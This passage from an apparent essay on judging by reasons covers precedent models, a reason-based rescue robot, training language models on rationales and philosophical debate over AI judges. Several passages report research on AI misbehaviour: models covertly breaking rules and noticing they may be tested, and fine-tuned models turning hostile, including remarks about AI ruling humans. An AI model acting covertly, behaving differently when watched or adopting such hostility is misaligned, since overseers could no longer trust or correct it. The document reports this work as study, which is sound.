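A past case consists of the factors present, the winning side, and a reason, which is some or all of the factors that favoured the winner. The case ranks one set of factors above an opposing set if the first set includes the whole reason and every factor in the second was present in the case. A collection of cases is inconsistent if it ranks each of two sets above the other, and a later court's decision must not make a consistent collection inconsistent. The result model is the version in which every reason includes all the factors that favoured the winner.

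The stated reason also restricts how a later judge may defend a verdict. Suppose the next defendant deceived the plaintiff (p1) and the information was available elsewhere (d1), but anyone could also have worked out the secret by taking the product apart (d3). The first case did not rank p1 above d3, so the judge may find for the defendant and give d3 as the reason. She may not give d1 alone as the reason, because the first case ranked p1 above it. A record of verdicts would not distinguish these two rulings, since they have the same facts and verdict, even though only the one based on d3 is consistent with the precedent.

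Horty argued in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) that courts are best understood as building a shared ranking of reasons, one case at a time, rather than as making and modifying rules. If he is right, a system fitted only to who won each case misses much of what the courts have decided.

### How much a reason settles

The four factors in the first case allow 16 combinations. The verdict alone settles the four that include both p1 and p2, and adding the judge's reason extends this to all eight that include p1.

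Liu and colleagues compare a body of precedents to a classifier, a function that assigns an outcome to every combination of factors. They show that recording the reason p1 constrains this classifier in the same way as recording a verdict for the plaintiff in a hypothetical case with only p1, d1 and d2. Within the model, a reason therefore adds the same information as a verdict on such a case. The hospital could in principle get this information by asking its staff about invented incidents, much as researchers tested networks on the pensioners' benefit with cases that failed one condition. But someone would have to guess which facts to remove, whereas a judge who states her reason has already identified the facts she didn't need.

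This equivalence assumes that each factor always favours the same side, which holists about reasons would dispute. The models do allow a factor's strength to depend on which other factors are present, since p1 and p2 together might outweigh something that neither outweighs alone. But they could not treat an audience's enjoyment as a factor if it makes most events better and cruel ones worse. Without the assumption, even a stated reason would not settle the new trade-secret case, because deception might count for the defendant when nobody had taken security measures. Such a reversal is absurd for deception, but less so for some considerations people cite in moral arguments.

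In realistic areas of law, a stated reason still leaves most cases open. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) considers cases described by 26 factors, which allow 2²⁶ combinations, or about 67 million. Under the result model, which ignores the judge's reason, a court can nearly always escape a precedent by pointing to some difference. Suppose 13 of the factors favour each side, and a precedent has four for the winner and three for the loser. The verdict alone settles 2⁹ × 2³ = 4,096 combinations. If the judge gives a single factor as her reason, the precedent settles eight times as many under the reason model, but that is still only one combination in 2,048.

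The paper's remedy is to record more of the argument's structure. If each factor bears on a particular issue, courts can settle the issues one at a time. In the paper's example, no issue depends on more than five factors or sub-issues, so at most 32 precedents would settle each issue, and fewer than 150 would settle the whole area of law, even without stated reasons.

Some considerations also come in degrees, such as how many outsiders a plaintiff has told. Horty reports in *Modifying the reason model* that when he extended the reason model to such cases, it unexpectedly became equivalent to the result model. Roughly, any small difference in degree can give the losing side a new reason. If the first plaintiff had told 10 people and the next has told 11, "at least 11 people knew" is a reason for the defendant that the first judge never considered. Horty had to change the model so that stated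 reasons would make a difference again.

### A robot with a package

Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed in 2022 that machines could acquire moral priorities the way courts do. Canavotto (2023), in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, describes this as a hybrid approach. Programmers who write down all of a machine's norms have to foresee every relevant circumstance, whereas someone who trains a machine on examples may not know which norms it has learned. Under the hybrid approach, people decide particular cases and give their reasons, and the machine must follow the resulting priorities. In one example, a robot looks after children, and their parents settle each new kind of conflict when it arises.

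*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent with a similar design. The agent moves around a simple grid, delivering a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about, and sometimes one falls into the water and will drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, it knocks them into the water. Reinforcement learning teaches it to deliver the package quickly, and a separate module restricts what it may do.

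This module starts with no moral rules. At each step, the environment supplies labels for the morally relevant facts, such as "someone is drowning" or "someone is on the bridge". The module looks up the rules these facts trigger and checks whether any move is compatible with all of them. If none is, higher-ranked rules override lower-ranked ones, and the module selects at random between rules it has not ranked. It then blocks every move that conflicts with the rules it has selected.

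A "moral judge", who could be a person or a program, watches an agent and objects to its wrong moves, and must give a reason for each objection. Suppose the agent waits for someone to clear the bridge while somebody else drowns. The judge tells it that it should have carried out a rescue because a person was drowning. If the agent has no rule linking drowning to rescue, it adds one. It also ranks this rule above the one it followed, so next time it will carry out the rescue.

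The agent ranks one rule above another for all future conflicts between them, whereas a ruling in Horty's legal model ranks a reason only above the opposing factors in that case. The agent's label for the bridge records only that someone is there, so the agent would put the rescue first whether one person or several stood in the way.

The designers supply the labels. Baum and colleagues also assume that the designers initially specify which moves count as carrying out a rescue. The agent's judge can cite only facts that already have labels, whereas a judge in court can treat a fact as a new factor when a lawyer points out that it matters, even if no earlier court considered it. If the drowning person were a strong swimmer who needed no help, nobody could teach the agent to consider this until a designer added a label for it.

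Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built the first working version, using a program with hand-written rules as the judge. The trained agent delivered its package in all 1,000 test episodes. Someone fell into the water in 631 of them, and the agent made a rescue every time. In 44 episodes, a person on the bridge blocked its way to someone drowning, and each time it pushed that person into the water, as the judge's ranking required.

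For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent without moral rules on a single reward that combined deliveries, rescues and a penalty for pushing. It also delivered every package and made all 874 of the rescues its episodes called for, but never pushed anyone. It had learned that if it waited one step for the bridge to clear, it could still reach the drowning person in time. It had also learned where a person was going to fall in, and would go there and wait. (It made more rescues because the other agent had often finished its delivery before anybody fell.)

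The reward-trained agent clearly did better here. Dargasz defends the first agent's priorities on the grounds that the judge did not know how long a person could stay afloat or how likely a collision was to push someone in. She then tested the first agent in a version where both were left to chance. A collision had a 50 per cent chance of pushing someone in, and a swimmer had a 10 per cent chance of drowning at each step. In 1,000 conflicts, the agent pushed people in 456 times and made 761 successful rescues. When she raised the chance of drowning to 30 per cent, the agent applied the same ranking and pushed people in 450 times, but made only 413 successful rescues. Dargasz argues that the agent's reasoning was still sound given what the judge knew, but admits that such results might make people resent the ranking.

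Stated reasons made the agent's priorities easy to inspect and correct, but could not make up for missing information. If the labels had included how long each person had left, the judge could have given a better reason. The experiment also used a judge who was always consistent, and Baum and colleagues leave contradictory human feedback to future work.

### Language models trained on reasons

People can give language models reasons as ordinary text, so the models don't need a list of factors. One simple method is to train a model to write a rationale followed by a verdict. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) used a large "teacher" model to write reasoning and a decision for each moral scenario, filtered the results, and trained smaller models to reproduce them.

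If x is the scenario, r the rationale and v the verdict, the main part of the loss is

−log p(r, v | x) = −log p(r | x) − log p(v | x, r)

The first term on the right is low when the model gives a high probability to the teacher's rationale. The second is low when it gives a high probability to the verdict, given the scenario and the rationale. The model can lower the second term by relying on the rationale, but if the scenario already makes the verdict predictable, it can do just as well without using the rationale. Chakraborty and colleagues add a term that penalises the smaller model when its reasoning disagrees in meaning with the teacher's. This term compares one piece of reasoning with another, so it doesn't ensure that the verdict depends on either.

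They report that the training transfers the larger models' moral competence to smaller ones. They also found that, even without this training, asking models to write out their reasoning before choosing raised average accuracy for every family of models tested. Writing a rationale therefore seems to affect the verdict. However, the reasons in these experiments came from models rather than from the people whose verdicts the models were predicting.

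Rationales can also accompany preference data, in which someone compares two answers and marks the better one. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just and colleagues (2024) had a model write an explanation of each choice, then trained models to predict the explanation as well as the preferred answer. They found that the models learned more efficiently from the same comparisons.

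Anthropic's original constitutional method (Bai et al., *Constitutional AI*, 2022) used written principles in two stages. In the first, a model answered harmful requests, then used principles drawn at random from a list of 16 to criticise and rewrite its answers. The researchers then trained a model on the rewritten answers. In the second, a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replaced human judgements of harmfulness in reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human feedback, and it was less evasive.

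Bai and colleagues trained the model on the rewritten answers without the criticisms, so the reasons affected it only through the answers they had helped to produce. They also tried having the model rewrite its answers without criticising them first. Criticisms made the rewritten answers less harmful for small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. Better answers are poor evidence that the written reasons were good, because the largest model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its rewritten answers were still usually better than the originals.

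In deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that Guan and colleagues described in 2024, a model learns the reasoning as well as the answer. Developers put the relevant part of a written safety policy in the prompt and have a model use it to reason about a user's request. Another model, which also sees the policy, scores the results. The developers keep the high-scoring ones, delete the policy from the prompts, and train the model to produce the reasoning and the answer without it. During reinforcement learning, a judging model then scores the answers without seeing the reasoning, because OpenAI did not want to reward reasoning for looking good.

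According to OpenAI, its o1 model resisted disguised harmful requests better than the earlier GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless ones. In a later test with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini using a policy against covertly breaking rules. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. The trained models' outputs also mentioned possible testing more often, which may explain part of the drop.

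Anthropic's 2026 constitution explains its principles, unlike the 2022 list, but the company's announcement included no experiment comparing training with and without the explanations. The results for OpenAI's models don't isolate the effect of reasons either, because the training also changed which answers the models learned to give.

### Training on bad reasons

If models learn from written reasons, bad reasons should also affect them. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Follow the Norm*, using rules of thumb about fairness and cheating from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday norms drawn partly from Reddit advice forums. Each rule came with a situation and an action. A language model expanded the situations into scenarios and, for a second training set, replaced the rules and actions with contrasting ones, which were much more self-interested. The researchers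 then trained two versions of each of three small models (LLaMA, Qwen and Pixtral), one on 2,894 norm-following examples and the other on their norm-breaking counterparts.

Researchers gave the models 100 dilemmas in which an assistant had to choose between revealing and concealing something, such as a favoured candidate's undeserved promotion. Two people sorted a sample of the justifications without knowing which version of a model had written each one. Of the original LLaMA's justifications, 40 per cent were based on rules or professional limits and another 40 per cent on moral principles such as honesty. In the norm-breaking version, 85 per cent were based on self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. The figure was about 65 per cent for Pixtral, whose answers were often incoherent. Qwen changed less, and about 70 per cent of its norm-breaking version's justifications were still moral.

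These percentages are rough because each model's sample had only 180 answers across nine conditions. LLaMA's 85 per cent means about 17 answers out of 20. The paper's term "misalignment" is hard to apply here, because confidentiality is the safe choice in its description of the dilemmas, but concealment is the failure in its results. Still, the change in LLaMA's justifications is large and does not depend on which choice was right.

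The researchers also asked the models to state a rule and choose an action for 1,819 new scenarios. A language model then judged whether each answer agreed with the original norm and whether the action agreed with the stated rule. The table gives the results for LLaMA as percentages.

| Version | Correct, action fits rule | Correct, action doesn't fit | Not correct, action fits rule | Not correct, action doesn't fit |
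|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.3 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 0.2 |
| Norm-following | 67.4 | 15.7 | 7.4 | 9.5 |
| Norm-breaking | 18.9 | 17.5 | 63.4 | 0.2 |

Most of the norm-breaking version's answers were wrong by the original norms but coherent. Surprisingly, training LLaMA on good rules made its answers less coherent. The action failed to fit the stated rule in about 25 per cent of the norm-following version's answers, compared with 1.4 per cent of the original model's. The model may have learned to produce rules and actions without connecting them. However, a second judging model often disagreed with the first about whether an action fitted a rule, so the finding needs confirmation.

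Prompting also easily overrode the training effect. When the prompt told LLaMA to be honest and fair, all sampled justifications from every version appealed to moral principles. When the prompt encouraged norm-breaking, 85 per cent of the original model's justifications cited self-interest.

Nguyen and colleagues changed the actions and the rules together, so their experiment cannot show what the reasons contributed by themselves. Testing that requires changing the reasons while keeping the answers the same. Betley and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, including remarks about AI ruling over humans. In another version, the assistant wrote the same code, but the user had asked for insecure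 code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. This model did not develop the same hostility.

A hospital could run a similar experiment by training two programs on the same verdicts about broken promises, but with different rationales, and comparing how they judge new incidents. If their judgements differed, the rationales must have caused the difference. Betley and colleagues' result makes a difference likely, although in their experiment the reasons appeared in the user's request instead of in the model's own answer.

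### What the Tortoise said

A sceptic might object that a written reason is just more text for a model to predict. If the hospital adds "because another patient was in danger" to its records, a program can learn that these words often come before "permissible" without treating the danger as a reason for anything. A further sentence, such as "danger to life outweighs a promise of company", only adds more words to predict.

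Lewis Carroll told a story in 1895, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, that makes this worry more precise. Achilles shows the Tortoise two premises and a conclusion:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees to C as soon as Achilles has written it in his notebook. But he still doesn't accept Z, because he wants to know why he must accept it given A, B and C. So Achilles adds D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles keeps adding premises to the notebook, but the Tortoise never draws the conclusion.

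The usual lesson is that a rule of inference cannot function as just another premise. To reason from A and B to Z, a person has to draw the inference, not just agree to a sentence that describes it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the story in the 1940s to argue that knowing how to reason is different from knowing that certain statements are true.

This lesson would support the sceptic if training only added sentences to a store, but training adjusts a model's parameters, and so changes what the model does when given a description of a case. A model that has learned to give Z a high probability after A and B has acquired a disposition to go from the premises to the conclusion, which the Tortoise lacked. Putting a constitution in a prompt is more like writing in Achilles' notebook, and it works only because earlier training has disposed the model to act on the text it is given.

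This answers the sceptic only in part, because training on reasons can produce a disposition other than the right one. Dargasz's robot and its judge shared a rule against pushing people off the bridge. The judge counted any step onto an occupied bridge as a violation, but the robot had learned only to avoid collisions, so it kept stepping onto the bridge and the judge kept objecting. Repeating the rule and its reason could not have fixed this, because the robot already had both. It would have needed different training in how to follow the rule.

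The hospital's program could go wrong in a similar way. It might learn to write "because another patient was in danger" whenever a report mentions blood or alarms, and to write "permissible" whenever it has given that reason. It would then be disposed to base its verdict on the stated reason, but the stated reason would not depend on whether anyone was in danger.

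## Predicting a judge and judging on a reason

The hospital's program could give the right verdict and a good reason for it without basing the verdict on that reason. Philosophers have long studied the same mismatch in people, often using an example from Kant.

### The honest shopkeeper

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same fair price because overcharging would be bad for business. Kant said the shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty but not from duty. There is a good moral reason not to cheat the child, and the shopkeeper may well know it, but he charges fairly to protect his profits. A person can therefore have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason.

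Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the act. The thought of profit, not the thought of the child's trust, causes the shopkeeper to be honest. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) suggests that this causal account might go back to David Hume. The account also applies to judgements. If the ward manager's liking for the nurse produces his verdict, then the verdict is based on that liking, whatever argument he gives.

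Davidson later described a case that poses a problem for the account. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he realises that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and also caused him to do so, but he did not let go for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The same can happen with judgements. Suppose the manager reads about the bleeding, feels faint, and ticks "permissible" to get the form off his desk. The bleeding is a good reason for this verdict, and reading about it caused the verdict, but he has not judged on the basis of it.

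The obvious repair is to require that the reason cause the judgement "in the right way", but philosophers disagree about what that way is. In *What is inference?* (2014), Paul Boghossian proposes that to infer something, a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of this. A depressive might think "I am having so much fun" and then, out of habit, "but there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second, but he has not inferred the second from the first. Boghossian's explanation is that he doesn't take the first to support the second.

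This condition excludes the faint manager too, but it is hard to say what "taking" involves. If it is just a further belief, that the bleeding supports the verdict, then Lewis Carroll's Tortoise could accept that belief and still not draw the conclusion. Boghossian connected taking with following a rule, and was prepared to treat rule-following as a basic notion that we may be unable to analyse. Other philosophers reject his condition because young children seem to reason before they have any idea of one thing supporting another. In practice, there is also no agreed way to tell whether a network takes one thing to support another.

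### The Martian and the syntax monster

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that data-driven systems can never base a legal decision on the right sort of reason, no matter how accurate they become. He imagines two creatures that predict judges' decisions perfectly.

The first imagined predictor, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a Martian in a universe where physical laws determine everything. It sees only particles and forces, and from these it works out what marks a judge's printer will leave on the paper. The second is a "syntax monster" in a universe where statistical patterns in existing texts determine all future texts. It predicts the ruling from the arrangement of characters in the parties' briefs and other documents. Both predict every ruling word for word. Now suppose people give them the judges' jobs.

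One of them rules that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can answer only that particles and forces were arranged in such a way that a human judge's printer would have produced this ruling. The monster can answer only that certain patterns of characters tend to follow others. Neither has addressed Tom's question, because he was asking what justifies making him pay. A human judge could also give a causal explanation, such as hunger, since a disputed study found that judges were harsher when they had not eaten for a while. But Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that if hunger were all she could cite, Tom could reasonably leave "with a chuckle" and keep his money.

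His argument has three premises:

1. A valid ruling must rest on something that answers a normative "why", meaning something that at least attempts to justify the ruling.
2. The outputs of data-driven systems rest on correlations.
3. Correlations do not answer a normative "why".
4. So these outputs are not valid rulings, even when they are identical to a good judge's.

This would still leave some jobs open to machines. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts the market, since the economist relies on correlations too. It could also write a newspaper's book reviews, if the editor didn't care about the reasons behind them. But the argument would affect more than courts. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks it counts against existing practices such as automated payment orders, and against automated loan decisions wherever the lender has to justify them.

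Ebrahimi Afrouzi grants that the monster may fully understand what it writes, and that a machine may be conscious, have workings that are open to inspection, and never make a mistake. He also sets a low standard for human judges, whose rationales need not be good ones. A judge who says "there is a rule that we should decide this way" meets the standard, even if she applies the rule mechanically and the rule is corrupt. Even a tyrant's whim would meet it. He does not oppose AI judges on every ground, and in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023) he answered the objection that such judges are never exposed to decisions like their own.

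He claims that most existing legal systems require a rationale and that giving this up would be a mistake, though he does not claim that every possible system must require one.

### Whether a persuasive opinion is enough

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2019) proposes to assess a would-be judge by its output and ignore how it produces that output. In his test, a program and, say, ten average human judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts evaluates them without knowing who wrote which. If the experts find the program's opinions at least as persuasive as the average judge's, he would in principle let it decide cases, provided it was secure against hacking. He still requires written opinions, because he expects that verdicts without them would not be credible.

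Volokh was writing about a program that did not yet exist. In January 2026, Ehrlich told fellow trial lawyers in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* that generative AI could already read both sides' papers and draft a ruling quickly and competently.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi points out that Volokh is careful to require only that the machine "articulate reasons supporting the decision", not that it explain how it reached the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that an onlooker could write a good legal argument for one of the Martian's rulings, but the ruling would still rest on the positions of particles. He thinks it makes no difference if the machine writes the argument itself.

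This reply holds for a machine that reaches a verdict first and then looks for an argument, but Volokh's program would use arguments to reach its verdict. It would construct a persuasive argument for each possible result and choose the result with the most persuasive one. However, a persuasive argument is not necessarily sound. The arguments the program chose might usually be sound, but that would change if the people it had to persuade were easily fooled.

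Ebrahimi Afrouzi also argues that when a judge could defend several outcomes equally well, the one she reaches is right partly because it came from a process that people had good grounds to adopt in advance. One such ground for existing courts is that they decide on reasons, which a court that decided on correlations would lack. Volokh can respond that people might also adopt a process because it is quick, cheap and less prone to some kinds of bias, especially if they cannot afford to use the existing courts. Ebrahimi Afrouzi blames court backlogs on underfunding, which governments could fix without machines. He accepts that the hard question is how much a rationale is worth to us, and his thought experiment does not answer it.

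Juries raise a more awkward problem for the requirement because they decide many of the most serious cases, deliberate in secret, and do not explain their verdicts. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls this objection powerful and sketches three answers without fully defending any of them.

Perhaps juries settle only questions of fact, for which correlations are good enough. Ebrahimi Afrouzi notices that this would also let machines serve as jurors. It also fits badly with cases in which a jury must decide whether someone behaved dishonestly or unreasonably, since these are partly questions of value. Perhaps each juror's vote has its own rationale. But 12 sensible rationales may not combine into one for the jury, just as the three hospital managers' rationales did not. Or perhaps it is enough that jurors vote on normative grounds, even if nobody hears them. This is the most promising answer, but Tom could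 not enforce such a requirement by asking why. If a juror's unspoken basis is enough, then a machine's failure to answer Tom does not disqualify it, and we need to know what its verdict is actually based on. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries.

### Correlations that justify

It is hard to see how the arrangement of characters in old documents could justify taking Tom's money. But some correlations help to justify decisions. Judges in some places may consider a defendant's criminal record when sentencing, partly because people with long records reoffend more often. Ebrahimi Afrouzi mentions such cases and accepts that human judges rely partly on correlations. He objects only to decisions with nothing normative behind them.

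Past rulings are a harder case for him. "Courts have nearly always made defendants like Tom pay" describes a regularity, but in a court that follows precedent it can also be a reason. Whether it's a good one depends on what "like Tom" means. The likeness is legally relevant if the earlier defendants had also borrowed money and failed to repay it, but not if the only similarity is that their lawyers also used a lot of semicolons. A system that compared cases by the factors in Horty's models would rely on regularities in past decisions but could still give Tom the right kind of answer.

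So the claim that correlations do not answer a normative "why" holds for correlations between legally irrelevant features, such as the character patterns the monster uses. Applying the claim to a real system requires finding out which features the system uses, and how.

### What training leaves open

According to Ebrahimi Afrouzi, better data and more computing power can make a system more accurate but cannot change the kind of reasoning it does. His example is automated content moderation. He cites Balagopalan and colleagues' finding that direct judgements about rule violations make better training data than descriptions, but argues that a system trained on either kind of data only predicts what a human moderator would flag.

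This may confuse how a system came about with what it now does. Training works by correlation, since it adjusts the parameters until the outputs agree with the labels. But the finished system performs some calculation on each new case, and we can't tell what that calculation is from the training procedure. Similarly, natural selection shaped every judge's brain by preserving whatever features went along with leaving more descendants, but a judge who orders Tom to pay is not reasoning about how many descendants anyone will have.

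Training a network directly on rulings is more like teaching a law student than like evolution, which arguably gave judges only a general ability to reason. For years, the student's teachers reward her for answers that agree with theirs. This helps explain why she now thinks as she does about debts, but it doesn't show that she decides cases by predicting her teachers' answers.

A small experiment shows that training by correlation can produce something other than a record of correlations. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a network to add numbers on a kind of clock with 113 hours, so that 60 + 58 gives 5. They used about 30 per cent of the possible pairs for training, and the network eventually learned to add the others too. When they examined its internal calculations, they found that it represented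 each number by angles and combined them using identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The training rewarded only agreement with the right answers, but the network had acquired a general method of addition. An accurate explanation of why it answered 5 would include 60, 58 and the method, but not how often 5 had followed those numbers in the training data, where this pair may never have appeared. Law is much messier than addition, and this result does not show that any network has found the reasons behind legal rulings. Bench-Capon's networks gave pensions to children, so they had clearly not found those reasons.

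Even if a system's purpose is to predict people, it may still capture their reasons. Suppose a judge's clerk drafts her rulings and wants only to guess what she will sign. His best method may be to read the statute, check whether its conditions hold, and ask whether an exception applies. He would then be predicting her by working through the reasons she would consider. The monster doesn't work this way, because Ebrahimi Afrouzi openly stipulates that it can consider only patterns of characters. Because of that stipulation, the monster can't serve as evidence about how real systems work.

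His concession about mechanical rule-following raises a further problem, because he denies that any AI system of the kind he discusses can manage even that. An ordinary hand-written program that checks the six conditions of the pensioners' benefit follows rules mechanically, if anything does. If training on well-chosen cases produced a network that carried out the same checks step by step, it would be odd to say that the program awards the benefit because the claimant meets the conditions while the network awards it because of correlations.

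Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that the program and the network differ because of their histories. A programmer wrote the program to express the rule, whereas nobody intended the network's weights to express anything. Kripke's remark that a machine's errors depend on what its designer intended gives this reply some support. But the reply changes the objection from one about correlations to one about the lack of an author. Engineers might be able to remedy this lack by inspecting the network, finding the rule in it, and adopting the network for that reason.

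This shows that a system's outputs could rest on reasons even though it learned from data, but not that the outputs of any particular system do.

### Brains and circuits

Another objection to Ebrahimi Afrouzi is that human judgements also come from a process that doesn't justify them, the firing of neurons. He has two replies.

He first says that the objection compares different levels. Neurons correspond to a computer's circuits, and human reasoning corresponds to the statistical processes that run on those circuits. He is right, but this still leaves the question of how to describe what happens at the higher level. For some trained systems, the best description might be that they check whether a set of conditions holds.

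His other reply is that reasoning does not reduce to the brain processes it depends on, whereas an algorithm does reduce to electrical activity in circuits. He says there is a widespread consensus that mental phenomena do not reduce in this way. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor developed one of the main arguments behind that consensus, that creatures with very different bodies could share the same mental state. Putnam compared this to a program, which can run on machines built from different parts. But if this is why minds do not reduce to neurons, algorithms do not reduce to circuits either.

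In a weaker sense, "reduces" could mean that the lower level determines everything at the higher one, so that two judges whose brains and surroundings were exactly alike could not reason differently. Algorithms reduce to circuits in this sense, but most philosophers who believe that people are wholly physical would say the same of minds. The argument works only if "reduces" has a sense that applies to algorithms but not to minds.

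Ebrahimi Afrouzi locates justification at the level of conscious human reasoning, but he also grants that machines might be conscious. Consciousness therefore may not distinguish judging on a reason from predicting a judge.

Dennett's Martian does not help Ebrahimi Afrouzi either. He thinks it would understand a computer's decisions in full detail. The Martian could predict everything that happens on Wall Street, but it would see only particles and miss the fact that people were buying and selling. Similarly, it would see every voltage in a chess computer, just as it would see every neuron in a broker, but it would miss the fact that the computer had moved its queen to escape a threat.

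*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* treats people and machines more evenly. It accepts that natural causes determine what an agent does, but counts behaviour as action when it can also be explained by the reasons the agent gave for it. On this view, describing a machine's circuits or training data does not rule out explaining its behaviour by reasons. But the agent must really have acted on those reasons, otherwise the ward manager's recited argument about bleeding would count.

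### A soldier without moral reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, ask more of machines than Ebrahimi Afrouzi does. They argue against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision each time. Their objection from the uncodifiability of morality implies that such weapons would make moral mistakes. They have a further argument, which would apply even to a weapon that attacked only the people a good soldier would attack:

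1. Anyone who decides matters of life and death should act for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one needs some attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act, or finding that it comes to mind as one deliberates.
3. Machines do not have such attitudes.
4. So there is a moral objection to letting machines make these decisions, even if they always decide correctly.

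Purves and colleagues support the first premise by describing a sociopathic soldier. The man does not enjoy hurting people, but he never treats the harm an act would cause as a reason against it. He joins the army in a just war, perhaps because he loves following orders. He kills many enemy soldiers and obeys all the rules about sparing civilians and avoiding excessive force. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes the passage in full. Purves and colleagues think anyone who is uneasy about sending this man to war should be just as uneasy about sending a machine.

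The soldier would easily satisfy Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who accepts "there is a rule" as a basis for a decision. The two arguments therefore need different replies. If a network actually applied a legal rule, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection would fail, but Purves and colleagues would still say that the network did not care about the rule or about Tom.

They think their objection could be outweighed if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They discuss a smart landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians, and accept that their objection applies to it but not to an ordinary mine, because only the smart mine chooses whom to kill. But the smart mine would spare civilians, which could make it better overall.

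Dombrovszki disputes the requirement that soldiers act for the right reasons. He argues that in traditional just war theory, right intention applies to the leaders who take a country to war. Soldiers act under orders, and their commanders bear the responsibility. Purves and colleagues knew they were extending the tradition and cited other philosophers who support the extension.

Dombrovszki also argues that the objection would count against driverless cars, which may sometimes have to choose whom to hit. Purves and colleagues had replied that such choices are rare for cars, whose purpose is peaceful, but routine for weapons. Dombrovszki thinks the difference in numbers is small, because soldiers are legitimate targets and only accidental killings of civilians should count. That answer seems to miss their point. If acting for the right reasons matters at all, it matters when killing a legitimate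 target, which weapons would do routinely.

Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, compares autonomous weapons with real soldiers instead of ideal ones. Some soldiers kill out of hatred or revenge. A machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either, and Young thinks this makes it preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act well. Only ideal soldiers would be better than machines in this respect. His conclusion depends on how often soldiers kill for bad reasons and how much worse that is than killing for no reason.

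The claim that machines lack the necessary attitudes has also become harder to assess. Purves and colleagues had in mind machines with a single narrow skill, which could not hold a conversation. Language models can discuss at length why a civilian's death matters. This doesn't prove that they believe it matters, but we cannot rule out such beliefs just by pointing to how limited machines are. Two of the three philosophers, Purves and Jenkins, later wrote *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* with Michael Skerker. In it, they acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter so much whether a person or a machine kills a soldier, and then look for an explanation.

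### Changing with the reasons

Testing whether a verdict changes with the reasons is easier than detecting an attitude. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza made responsiveness to reasons central to a theory of moral responsibility. On their view, people are responsible for an act only if the process that produced it would have led them to act differently in at least some cases where there was good reason to.

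A similar standard can apply to judgements. A person or system should give different verdicts on two cases if the cases differ in a reason that ought to change the verdict, and the same verdict if they differ only in irrelevant ways. Both requirements are necessary. A program that calls every broken promise permissible meets only the second, and one that changes its verdict whenever a word changes meets only the first.

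By this standard, several of the cases described above fail because the verdict or act, though right, depends on the wrong thing. Kant's shopkeeper treats the child fairly, but he would cheat a tourist if he were sure nobody would find out. The manager who likes the nurse would reach a different verdict about a colleague he disliked. The hospital's vocabulary program would no longer excuse the nurse if someone rewrote the report without mentioning blood.

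Fischer and Ravizza distinguished recognising reasons from acting on them. They required a person to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern. If a nurse would leave one patient for another who had lost a litre of blood, but not for one who had lost two, we would doubt that she grasped why blood loss matters. They were more lenient about acting on reasons, since someone who sees that she ought to leave her coffee and help, but stays where she is, can still be to blame. A program that outputs only verdicts gives us no way to tell these two abilities apart. A language model might mention a consideration and then disregard it, so one can test it for both. (People, too, sometimes cite considerations that played no part in what they did.)

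The standard is weaker than basing, and it leaves the tester to decide which reasons are relevant. If the hospital's testers thought that promises to poor patients didn't count, they would mark a program down for treating rich and poor patients alike. Responsiveness also doesn't require a consideration to play the same part from one case to the next, so the lookup table for Dutch tort law would pass. Fischer and Ravizza thought responsibility required more than responsiveness. The process also had to be the person's own, meaning that she had come to see herself as answerable for what it led her to do.

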